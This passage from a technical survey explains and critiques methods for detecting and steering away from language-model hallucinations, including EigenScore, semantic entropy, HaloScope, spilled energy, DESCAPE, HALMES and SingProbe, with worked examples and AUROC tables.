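The model answers a question $K$ times, with $K = 10$ in the main experiments. For each answer, the program keeps the last token's hidden state at the middle layer and subtracts the average of the vector's entries from every entry. It then computes the dot product of each pair of vectors, including each vector with itself. The results fill a table $\Sigma$ with $K$ rows and $K$ columns, which the paper calls a covariance matrix. EigenScore is

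$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. The constant $\alpha = 0.001$, added along the table's diagonal, keeps the logarithm finite.

The determinant of $\Sigma$ is the squared volume of a box whose edges are the answer vectors. If all the vectors point the same way, the box is flat and its volume is zero. The more their directions differ, the larger the volume and the score, so a higher EigenScore indicates a higher risk of hallucination.

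With two answers whose vectors have length 1 and cosine $c$, the calculation is short:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\left(1.001^2 - c^2\right)$$

Two identical answers score −1.35, two with a cosine of 0.96 score −0.55, and two with a cosine of 0 score 0.00. These values use a base-10 logarithm, which the formula doesn't specify but which matches the scores printed in *INSIDE*. More than half of the range lies between cosines of 1 and 0.96, so the score changes most sharply when the answers first begin to differ.

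The score also depends on the vectors' length. If the two vectors at right angles were ten times as long, the score would be 2 instead of 0, although the answers would disagree just as much. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be useless for another.

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on four sets of questions. CoQA and SQuAD supply a passage, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA don't. An answer counted as correct if a separate model rated it as close enough to the reference answer. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-7B:

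| Questions | EigenScore | Word overlap among the ten answers | Average token log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.641 |
| SQuAD | 0.815 | 0.749 | 0.575 |
| Natural Questions | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.836 |

Hidden states help most on questions that come with passages, which tend to have longer answers. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, they add nothing, and scoring with the probabilities of a single answer works slightly better than scoring with ten answers and their vectors. Generating the extra answers takes nearly all the time, since computing the score takes only about 0.06 seconds.

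### Semantic entropy: agreement in meaning

Semantic entropy applies the same idea to the text itself. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. The program samples about ten answers and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model decides. The score is the entropy of the groups:

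$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

In the simplest version, $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose we ask a model ten times when the Eiffel Tower opened. Seven answers give 1889 in various wordings, two give 1887 and one gives 1899. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. It would also be 0.80 if seven answers gave 1899, two gave 1889 and one gave 1887, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups.

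Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and task without supplying passages, so the errors are false answers rather than unsupported ones. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, and 0.687 for a logistic probe trained on hidden states with truth labels. The probe is a weak baseline, though, because each dataset had only 400 training examples, far fewer than a hidden state has entries.

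The grouping can go wrong. When LLaMA 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the program put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer. Long texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of new answers to those questions.

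EigenScore and semantic entropy each give all ten sampled answers to a question the same score, so their within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5 and they can't be used to choose between the answers. The program could instead pick an answer from the largest group of answers that share a meaning, but the entropy doesn't preserve the group sizes.

### Predicting the entropy from one hidden state

Generating ten answers to check one takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) used a Bayesian estimate of the entropy to reduce the number of answers needed for the same performance by 41% on average. The detector in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) needs extra answers only during training.

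"Semantic Entropy Probes" trains a logistic probe to predict, from one hidden state per question, whether the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers is high or low. The cutoff between high and low is the value that makes the entropies within each group as uniform as possible. Training doesn't require the correct answers to the questions. After training, the probe needs only a single hidden state as input.

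The probes predicted high entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Their predictions also shifted in the right direction when Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the passages for TriviaQA questions, even though the probes had been trained only on questions without passages. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell.

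One of the best results is on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, many of which call for a yes or a no. Answers to those can form only a few groups, so their entropy is low. Kossen and colleagues suspect that a probe can do well on BioASQ just by recognising yes-or-no questions.

Predicting entropy is useful only if entropy predicts errors. The entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on truth labels when the questions were of the kind used in training. They did better than those probes on new kinds of question, by 2 to 10 points of AUROC depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's hidden states than truth is because uncertainty is a property of the model itself. They also mention that probes trained on truth labels may do worse because they pick up clues specific to one dataset.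 Computing the entropy from ten generated answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

The probes worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Probing there takes even less compute, because a program could decline to answer without generating any tokens. The result also means that much of what the probes detect is a property of the question.

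### The same false answer ten times

Chen and colleagues give two examples that show the main weakness of measuring agreement. When asked what the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, LLaMA-7B correctly answered "electors" every time. When asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, it answered "the detroit red wings" every time, although the Montreal Canadiens have won more. Both sets of answers have an EigenScore of −2.63 and a semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold on either score can accept the first answer and reject the second.

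Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They count an error as consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's most likely answer. They tested detectors on consistent and inconsistent errors separately, using four models and two datasets, and mixed each set of errors with an equal number of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

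| Score | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Probe trained on truth labels, same dataset | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Probe trained on truth labels, other dataset | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.86 to 0.92 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition of a consistent error. Such an error has zero entropy, the lowest possible, so it ties with every correct answer that the model repeats and ranks as safer than every correct answer that varies. If 90% of the correct answers have zero entropy, the AUROC is half of that, 0.45. It can exceed 0.5 only if the detector uses a different set of samples from the one that defined the error, which probably explains the few figures above 0.5.

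The probes also do worse on consistent errors but stay well above chance. They are trained on labels that come from reference answers, so they can learn to flag some false answers that the model gives every time.

How much this hurts in practice depends on what share of the errors are consistent. If semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on consistent ones, its overall AUROC would be 0.81 when one error in five is consistent and 0.68 when half are. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that trend continues in newer models, measuring agreement will become less useful.

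Chen and colleagues had anticipated the problem and tried to reduce it. They noticed extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer and suspected that these made the model overconfident, so they clipped the highest and lowest 0.2% of values while the model generated its answers. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by about one point.

The printed examples make clipping look less convincing. Before clipping, LLaMA-7B always named Freddie Mercury as the singer on "The Great Gig in the Sky". After clipping, one of the samples named Clare Torry, the correct singer, but the score was still too low to flag the answer. Asked who the player is in *Assassin's Creed 4*, the model answered "Edward Kenway" every time without clipping. With clipping, it also named Connor, Ezio and Alexander Hamilton, and the score rose enough to flag the answer. The paper counts this as a success because the reference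 answer is "third-person perspective", but Edward Kenway is the game's main character, so clipping made the model less consistent on a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues reasonably answer the general objection by saying that they never meant semantic entropy to catch consistent errors. They designed it to detect "confabulations", which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed would give a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. A misconception learned from the training data has a different cause, and they argue that it needs a different remedy. They state that their method does not guarantee factuality.

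They also argue that arbitrary errors are a large part of the problem, because semantic entropy beat a supervised probe that could in principle detect both arbitrary and consistent errors. The probe's small training sets weaken this argument. Still, it would be hard for semantic entropy to reach an average AUROC of 0.79 if most errors were consistent.

These scores are useful even though they don't catch every error. Semantic entropy works on new subjects without any labelling, and its simplest version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with models whose internals are secret. The entropy probes also work on new subjects without labelling, and they avoid the repeated sampling. But a user can't treat a low score as a sign that an answer is true, because even a perfect entropy probe would give the Red Wings answer the lowest possible risk.

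A second model can help, because models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. Tan and colleagues feed each answer to another model, train a probe on that model's hidden states, and combine its score with the original probe's. For consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination, so adding the original probe's score helped little.

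This remedy requires truth labels again. Simply comparing the two models' answers would require no labels and should expose many consistent errors, but it wouldn't show which model was wrong.

### HaloScope: guessing the labels

In *HaloScope*, Du, Xiao and Li (2024) start with unlabelled answers to different questions, one per question. Instead of agreement, they use each answer's position in the latent space to guess whether it is false. They then train a classifier on the guesses as if they were real labels.

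The program takes the last token's hidden state for each question and answer, and subtracts the average over all the answers. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which the vectors vary most, with a number $\sigma_j$ for how much they vary along each. The score of an answer with centred vector $f_i$ is

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,(f_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

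An answer far from the average along the main directions gets a high score. Answers that score above a threshold become the "false" examples for the classifier, and the rest become the "true" ones.

Suppose there is one main direction, and five answers lie at −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4 along it. Their squared distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16. With a threshold of 5, HaloScope flags the fifth answer as likely false. This assumes that most answers are true and that false ones are unusual, so false answers should lie farther out. But the fifth answer could stand out because it is the only one on its topic or the only full sentence. Its score would be the same even if it were the only true answer.

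HaloScope therefore uses typicality as a proxy for truth. It never checks whether the model repeats itself, so it does not share the exact weakness of the agreement scores. It has a related weakness, though, because a false answer that looks like the true majority will end up among the "true" training examples.

Du and colleagues do check the guesses against the truth to some extent. They use 100 question-and-answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. HaloScope thus needs far fewer labels than an ordinary probe, but not zero. The AUROCs for Llama-2-7B-chat are:

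| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| EigenScore | 0.519 | 0.740 | 0.717 | 0.464 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.785 |

HaloScope scores highest on every dataset, by a wide margin on TruthfulQA and on TyDiQA, which tests reading comprehension. The agreement methods' low scores on TruthfulQA make sense because its questions invite common misconceptions that a model may well repeat. A classifier trained on real labels for the same TruthfulQA answers reached 0.810, only 0.024 more than HaloScope. With about 200 test questions, that gap could easily be due to chance.

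Using $\zeta_i$ directly, without training the classifier, gave lower AUROCs on all four datasets, so the classifier can improve on the guesses it learns from. This is plausible if the errors in the guesses are fairly random, since a classifier fitted to many examples tends to average them out. If the errors are systematic, the classifier will learn them.

Du and colleagues also took the main directions from TriviaQA, used them to guess labels on TruthfulQA, and got an AUROC of 0.763, close to the original 0.786. The directions seem to carry over well, but they still trained the final classifier on TruthfulQA answers, so this doesn't show that a finished detector works on new kinds of question.

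In controlled tests, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that HaloScope and other label-free scores performed near chance, while *SpanUQ* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.820 for HaloScope. The two papers describe different methods under that name, and neither result is a reliable test of the one Du and colleagues originally proposed. The original scores the part of a vector that lies along the main directions, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu score the part that remains. The version in *SpanUQ* fits a logistic regression to compressed last-layer hidden states, and its description doesn't mention guessed labels.

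### Comparing a model's numbers with each other

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, present a different kind of label-free score that uses the logits, the raw numbers that go into the softmax. It needs only one answer and no training or sampling.

Their starting point is that one can read a softmax as an energy model, in which likelier text has lower energy. Let $f_i(v)$ be the logit for token $v$ after the first $i$ tokens. If the program picks $v$, the usual formulas give two values for the energy of the text up to and including it:

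$$-f_i(v) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\ln\sum_{u} e^{f_{i+1}(u)}$$

The expression on the left uses the logit of the chosen token. The one on the right, from the next step, adds up all the ways the text could continue. The two would be equal in a single consistent energy model, but they usually differ in a real language model, and Minut and colleagues call the difference spilled energy. For example, if the logit is 14.0 and the logarithm on the right is 15.5, the two differ by 1.5. A companion measure, marginalized energy, needs only one step.

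The method locates the tokens that contain the answer, such as the year in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, then tests for errors there. On nine benchmarks with Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, it was competitive with other detectors and generalized across tasks. In their conference slides, Minut and colleagues also count biased output and failures of common sense as hallucinations, so the target is broader than false statements.

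Spilled energy depends on information that the output probabilities don't contain. Adding 5 to every logit at one step shifts the energy computed from those logits by 5, but it leaves the probabilities at that step unchanged because the softmax cancels the shared factor. Ordinary training adjusts the model only through its probabilities, so it doesn't directly push the two energies that spilled energy compares to match, or their difference to be larger for false answers. Experiments have found that the difference tracks errors, but the theory doesn't explain why.

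*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also uses logits, but combines them with groups of sampled answers. They designed the method for cases where semantic entropy fails. Semantic entropy is always zero for ten identical answers, but the answers' logits can be high for one question and low for another. Both methods could therefore, in principle, separate "electors" from "the detroit red wings". Tan and colleagues' sets of consistent errors would be a good test of this.

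## Scores that steer generation

If the score is available while the model is still writing, a program can use it to reject a candidate, go back and rewrite, or change how it picks the next tokens, whereas a detector that runs on a finished answer can only flag it. Token-Guard, for example, rejects tokens and rewrites fragments. KCTS, an early method from 2023, uses a separate classifier to check candidate text against supplied knowledge. Most newer systems take their scores from the running model instead.

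### Accepting the longest good draft

Kingetsu, Yokoo and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, have the model draft four continuations of ten tokens each. A gate then scores every prefix of every draft: the first token, the first two, and so on up to all ten. For each prefix, it averages the tokens' hidden states at every layer, which gives a path of vectors from the bottom of the model to the top. Let $M_l$ be the distance between the vectors at layers $l$ and $l+1$, $A_l$ the angle between them, and $Z$ the direct distance from the first vector to the last. Over $L$ steps, the score is

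$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\left(\sum_l \frac{M_l}{Z}\cos A_l\right)^2 + \left(\sum_l \frac{M_l}{Z}\sin A_l\right)^2}$$

Earlier work found that coherent reasoning takes a smooth path through the layers, while mistaken reasoning moves erratically or stagnates. The score is based on this finding, but its formula only partly matches it. Uneven angles lower the score, but if the angle is the same at every layer, the square root reduces to the length of the path divided by $Z$, so a path with detours scores higher than a direct one.

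The gate takes a weighted average of these scores over each prefix of a draft and accepts the longest prefix whose average is above a threshold. It starts with all ten tokens and then tries shorter prefixes, so it can accept a draft whose first three tokens would have failed alone. Kingetsu and colleagues use 50 unlabeled prompts to set the threshold so that a target share of text passes, regardless of how much of that text is correct. If no draft passes, the program falls back on greedy decoding, so it always produces text.

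The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), and on the AIME mathematics competitions, which have 30 questions a year. The "best of four" column shows the results of using the same kind of score to pick one of four complete answers.

| Model and questions | One answer | Majority of four | Best of four by score | Gate |
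|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 74.4 | 81.3 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 24.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 96.7 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 57.0 | 58.3 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 75.8 | 80.3 | 71.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3 | 72.8 | 60.0 | 70.7 |

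The gate beats a majority vote except on AIME, and with Qwen3-8B it was 2.6 to 7.9 times as fast on the first three sets. With 100 questions, a lead of one or two points could be chance, but Llama's gains of 11.1 and 8.7 points over a single answer on the first two sets are less likely to be.

The gain may not come from the hidden states. When Kingetsu and colleagues replaced their hidden-state score with the average log-probability of the drafted tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92.0% to 90.7% (standard deviation 2.1 points). The hidden-state score had a clearer advantage in speed, because it doesn't require computing probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

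Another worry is that the gate accepted the largest share of drafts on GPQA, where the model was wrong most often. With a threshold set on MATH500, it accepted 97.5% of drafts on GPQA, about 74% on AIME, 34% on MATH500 and 23% on GSM8K. The results in the table use a separate threshold for each benchmark, except on AIME, where each year's threshold comes from the other year. Kingetsu and colleagues found only a weak relationship between acceptance and correctness, and on GPQA and AIME the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers largely overlapped. They conclude that the gate removes clearly poor drafts but can't fully detect subtle errors.

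### Penalising a token before the model writes it

The gate can score text only after the model has drafted it. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) avoid this with DESCAPE, a system described in *Look Before You Leap*, an unrelated paper with the same main title. DESCAPE joins the current hidden state, which all candidates share, to each candidate's input embedding and feeds both to a small network, which scores each candidate without running the model again.

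Ryu and colleagues did not train the network on truth labels. It estimates how much a particular group of seven neighbouring feed-forward blocks contributes to a candidate's probability:

$$\delta(v) = \ln p(v) - \ln p_{\text{off}}(v)$$

Here $p_{\text{off}}$ is the token's probability when the program sets the output of those blocks to zero. If $\delta = 3$, the blocks make the token about 20 times as likely. In three models, $\delta$ was near zero for function words and higher for names, numbers and answers. Hallucinated tokens had extreme values of $\delta$ more often than other tokens.

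DESCAPE uses beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the ones with the highest total log-probability. It adds 0.3 to a candidate's log-probability if $\delta$ is between 0.5 and 3, and subtracts half the excess over 3 if $\delta$ is larger. A candidate with $\delta = 5$ therefore loses 1.0, which is equivalent to multiplying its probability by 0.37. This rule is based on the assumption that a moderate contribution from these blocks indicates a remembered fact and a very large one indicates an error, although a correct fact can also have a very large $\delta$.

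On biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B, the share of claims that a reference source supports rose from 47.1% to 67.2%. The share rose only from 47.0% to 47.9% with Mistral-7B and from 40.7% to 40.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. The score may account for little of Llama's gain. In a pilot with 100 samples, the same program reached 57.8 with the bonus and penalty switched off and 61.6 with both on, a gain of about 4 points instead of 20.

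On TruthfulQA, DESCAPE made Llama's answers more informative (78.2% instead of 69.9%) but slightly less truthful (62.0% instead of 62.9%). In all three models, using the network's estimate of $\delta$ gave a higher combined score for truth and informativeness than using the real $\delta$. If the real $\delta$ were a good guide to truth, replacing it with an imperfect copy should normally make the results worse.

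### Going back to correct an error

Another option is to let the model write, then undo its errors. In *DSVD*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding, which checks the model's output in parallel with generation. When the system detects an error, it rolls the text back and corrects it. They report better truthfulness in question answering and better factual accuracy in longer text across five benchmarks, with larger gains when they combined the system with other decoding methods.

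Rollback has an advantage over judging tokens in advance because the detector can score a name or number once it is complete. But the model must then be made to write something different, since greedy decoding from the same point would produce the same words again. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) applies rollback to image descriptions, scoring each object once its full name has been generated. If the risk is too high, the program returns to the token before the name, blocks the name and its synonyms, and resumes generation.

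In tests on programming tasks, *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) uses a milder remedy, reducing the weight of continuations that have already failed. The program checks the code after each statement and, where possible, goes back to the line that caused a reported error. It uses the model's uncertainty to choose where to go back only after two failures in the same place. This order is sensible because an error message is much better evidence than a score, but ordinary prose rarely produces error messages.

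Blocking a word does not necessarily remove the mistake. If a program blocks "sofa", the model might write "couch" instead, and a checker that doesn't recognise the new word will let it through. *CLOSE* (2026), which also uses rollback for image descriptions, counts captions in which a rejected object returns in another form.

Going back is also harder to implement in some newer models. An ordinary transformer stores separate data for each token, so a program can delete the data after a given point. Some layers of Qwen3.5 instead keep a running summary from which later tokens can't be removed, so the program in *CLOSE* saves copies of the summary for the last 16 steps. Restoring a copy reproduced the original continuation exactly in all 16 tests. When the program recomputed the summary in one pass, small rounding differences changed the continuation in three of the tests.

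### Deciding when to intervene

Some systems use the score to switch on a separate correction method, so the score only has to identify where a hallucination is likely. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that describe images, where a hallucination is usually a mention of an object that isn't in the picture.

The correction method is contrastive decoding. It runs the model a second time with a degraded input, such as a distorted image, and combines the logits $f(v)$ from the normal run with the logits $f'(v)$ from the degraded one:

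$$(1+\alpha)\,f(v) - \alpha f'(v)$$

Suppose "fork" has a logit of 5.0 with the clear image and 4.8 with the distorted one, while "cat" has 4.6 and 2.0. With $\alpha = 1$, "fork" scores 5.2 and "cat" scores 7.2. "Cat" scores higher because its logit depends more on the image.

Contrastive decoding normally runs at every step, which can damage correct descriptions. HALMES therefore uses a gate that scores a window of recent tokens. The score is based on attention rather than hidden states. It uses how much the model attends to the image, the prompt and its own earlier text, and how widely it spreads its attention. Hu and colleagues trained the gate on descriptions of 5,000 images, using the text before each object name and a label for whether the object was in the image. On Qwen3VL-8B, the gate had an AUROC of 0.913, flagged 86.4% of the segments that led to a hallucinated object, and wrongly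 flagged 12.9% of the others. On InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 0.905, 87.2% and 19.9%.

In use, however, contrastive decoding was active at about 70% of steps. About 14% of the objects that Qwen3VL-8B names on ordinary photographs are hallucinated, so the detection figures suggest an alarm before roughly 23% of object names. The test used only text just before an object name, while the running program scores every position and uses two thresholds to avoid constantly switching the intervention on and off. Either difference could explain the gap. The false-alarm rate on prepared segments is evidently a poor predictor of how often the system will intervene.

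Hu and colleagues ran the kind of control that Token-Guard lacks. On 100 new images, they switched contrastive decoding on at random or in a fixed cycle, for the same share of steps, 70%. The table gives percentages averaged over five contrastive methods.

| When contrastive decoding is on | Named objects that are hallucinated | Descriptions with a hallucination | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
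| Never | 14.45 | 37.02 | 38.77 |
| Always | 13.11 | 36.44 | 40.68 |
| Random 70% of steps | 14.60 | 36.85 | 40.80 |
| Seven steps in every ten | 14.67 | 36.48 | 41.03 |
| When HALMES triggers it | 12.29 | 32.40 | 44.81 |

The gate's timing therefore seems to matter, though the test used only 100 images. On AMBER, a different benchmark, HALMES compares less favourably with ordinary sampling. Qwen3VL-8B hallucinated in 35.6% of responses with ordinary sampling and in 37.3 to 40.0% with HALMES, depending on the contrastive method. With InternVL3.5-8B, HALMES did better than ordinary sampling for four of the five methods.

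*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the technology company Ant Group, describes a more general monitor. It reads the hidden states of every token at three layers and computes separate scores for harmful requests, unsafe responses and hallucinations. The hallucination labels used in training apply to whole answers and cover incorrect, fabricated and unsupported content, so the score does not distinguish false claims from unsupported ones. SingProbe uses the highest token score as the score for the answer. It increases the time per token by less than 0.5%.

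On six sets of ready-made answers, SingProbe on the model Ling-3.0-flash had an average AUROC of 0.80 for detecting hallucinations. When the model wrote its own answers to questions from seven other datasets, the average was 0.73, ranging from 0.49 on a set of reasoning tasks to 0.86 on SQuAD. The AUROC of the unrelated DRIFT by Bhatnagar and colleagues fell further, from 0.80 to 0.65. The change in questions may explain part of both drops, but the lower figures are more relevant to steering because steering always acts on text the model is writing.

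### Why choosing is harder than detecting

Suppose a threshold stops 95% of false fragments. That is a good result if the program checks one fragment and stops. If it keeps drawing new candidates until one passes, every false candidate is another opportunity for the scorer to make a mistake. With $k$ independent false candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

This is 5% for one candidate, 18.5% for four and 40% for ten. Token-Guard's repair loop can test four versions of a fragment, the original and three rewrites.

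The harm from false fragments that pass the threshold depends on the other candidates. Suppose true fragments pass 80% of the time, false ones pass 5% of the time, and two of ten candidates are true. On average, 1.6 true candidates and 0.4 false ones pass, so a fifth of what passes is false. If the model can't produce the right answer and all ten candidates are false, everything that passes is false. The same threshold therefore gives the worst results on the questions the model is least able to answer.

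Real candidates are not independent. If a model writes the same wrong date ten times and the scorer gives it the same score each time, the chance that it passes stays at 5%, but drawing more candidates won't produce the right date. Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, make this objection to methods that resample whole answers. Their system scores each fragment with a second model that has broader knowledge. If the second model assigns the fragment a much lower probability than the first model does, the program tries other tokens there and keeps the highest-scoring path. This helps with errors the two models don't share, but the program still picks whatever the second model scores highest, even when it is wrong.

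Choosing the highest-scoring candidate requires no threshold, but it becomes less reliable as the number of false candidates grows. Suppose the scores of true and false candidates follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.92. With one true and one false candidate, the true one scores higher 92% of the time. With one true and nine false, it scores highest only about 67% of the time, because it has to outscore all nine. With an AUROC of 0.80, that falls to about 40%. These figures assume that the scorer's errors are independent. If it systematically overrates some kind of false text, such as fluent but vague sentences, a larger pool is more likely to contain such text, which can then score highest.

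The best-of-four results by Kingetsu and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. Across all their models and question sets, picking the highest-scoring of four answers was less accurate than taking a single answer in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average loss was 1.6 points. Picking at random would have matched the single answer. In those 11 comparisons, then, wrong answers tended to score higher than right answers to the same question, although many of the differences in accuracy are small.

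The largest loss was 7.3 points, for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Llama lost 4.2 points on MATH500, and its reported answer length rose from 1,611 tokens to 3,845, so the score may have favoured overlong answers.

The same kind of score works better inside the gate, but the reason is unclear. The score may be more reliable on ten-token drafts than on long answers, or the gain may come from another part of the procedure. Kingetsu and colleagues ran a version of the gate that always picks the lowest-scoring draft, which would be an excellent test of whether the score matters, but they report only its running time. If this version also reached 98% accuracy on GSM8K, the gain would not come from the score.

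SingProbe's developers measured how the benefit changes as selection gets stricter, but they used its score for unsafe responses rather than its hallucination score. They took 16 unfinished responses that could continue safely or unsafely, generated 24 continuations of 64 tokens for each, and recorded the score at the end of each continuation. They then completed every continuation eight times and had another model judge the 3,072 results. About 76% were unsafe. Removing the half of the continuations with the highest risk scores reduced this to 53%, as low as removing the half that turned out worst.

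That match is less impressive than it looks, because removing half of the continuations can't bring the unsafe rate from 76% to below 52%, even if every completion of the removed ones is unsafe. When the program keeps only the best tenth, perfect knowledge of the outcomes would bring the rate almost to zero, but SingProbe's score only brings it down to about 22%. The score is good at finding the worst continuations but less good at finding the safest, which a program needs to do when it has to choose one. The experiment also seems to rank the continuations of all 16 responses together, so some of the improvement may come from keeping the safer responses, which isn't possible when the program has only one response to finish.

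### What wrong interventions cost

An extended version of SingProbe for medical advice has the most detailed figures on the costs. It monitors a medical model with 100 billion parameters and, when the scores are high enough, switches on contrastive decoding. Here the second run uses a copy of the model that the developers trained to write medical errors, such as wrong doses. They chose thresholds on separate data for three limits on the false-alarm rate:

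| Limit on false alarms | Harmful answers caught | Interventions that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.7% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 32.4% | 93.9% |
| 1% | 12.0% | 96.8% |

The last column is high partly because, judging by the other figures, about 70% of the test answers were harmful. If only one in ten were harmful, about 36% of the interventions at the 10% setting would be justified.

Catching an error does not guarantee correcting it. The intervention turned 12.6% of wrong answers into safe ones and another 12.5% into answers of uncertain quality, but it also spoiled 1.84% of the safe answers. At these rates, the system spoils more safe answers than it fully repairs if fewer than about 13% of the original answers are wrong. When the developers limited each intervention to 64 tokens, this break-even point rose to about 18%. Whether the intervention is worthwhile also depends on the harm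 involved, since preventing one dangerous dose may matter more than keeping several safe answers from becoming vague.

Running the correction all the time lowered the medical model's score on AIME problems from 66.7 to 60.0, while the selective version never triggered on them and left the score unchanged. Constant correction also increased the average time per request from 37 seconds to 61. The developers estimate that a single 64-token intervention would increase it to only 39 seconds.

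HALMES has a similar tradeoff. In most settings, it improved around 60% of the descriptions that constant contrastive decoding had made worse, but it also worsened some that contrastive decoding had improved.

DESCAPE takes about 10% more time per token than greedy decoding. When the model already ranked the correct token first, DESCAPE left it there in 97.9 to 99.9% of cases. But the risk of displacing a correct token adds up over an answer. A 1% chance at each step gives a 15% chance of displacing at least one in 16 tokens.

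Ryu and colleagues also tested whole answers to questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy rose from 34.67% with ordinary beam search to 35.67% with DESCAPE, which kept 84.62% of the answers that beam search had got right. These percentages are consistent with a test of 300 questions in which DESCAPE lost 16 correct answers and gained 19, a net gain of three that could easily be due to chance.

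Refusals rose from 0.33% to 1.67%, or from one question to five if the test had 300. This increase is small compared with the loss of about half the correct answers with the entity probes by Obeso and colleagues. But those probes stopped the model whenever the risk was too high, whereas DESCAPE only reranks candidates and has no rule for stopping when all of them are bad. Ryu and colleagues leave open how to use their signal to make the model decline when it lacks the necessary knowledge.

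## What the scores are calibrated against

The meaning of a risk score depends on what its developers fitted or tuned it to. A score of 0.8 may mean an 80% chance that the passage is wrong, an 80% chance of some other event, or not a probability at all. The difference matters because flagging or rewriting a passage makes sense only if the passage is likely enough to be wrong.

### What a score of 0.8 can mean

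The table compares seven targets. The percentages in the first five rows hold only if the score is calibrated, which developers often do not check.

| Target | Example | What 0.8 can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on spans | Detectors trained on RAGTruth | Annotators would mark 80% of such spans as unsupported by the source |
| A judge model's verdict | HaluNet, by Tong and colleagues | The judge would reject 80% of such answers |
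| Similarity to a reference answer | The detector by Sharma and colleagues | 80% of such answers differ too much from the reference to count as correct |
| Presence in a catalogue | HALMES | 80% of the objects named at such points are not on the list of objects in the image |
| Agreement among samples | Semantic entropy probes | For 80% of such questions, the model's answers vary widely in meaning |
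| F1 of final answers | Token-Guard | The text passes every cut-off, since high scores are good here, but 0.8 is not the chance of anything |
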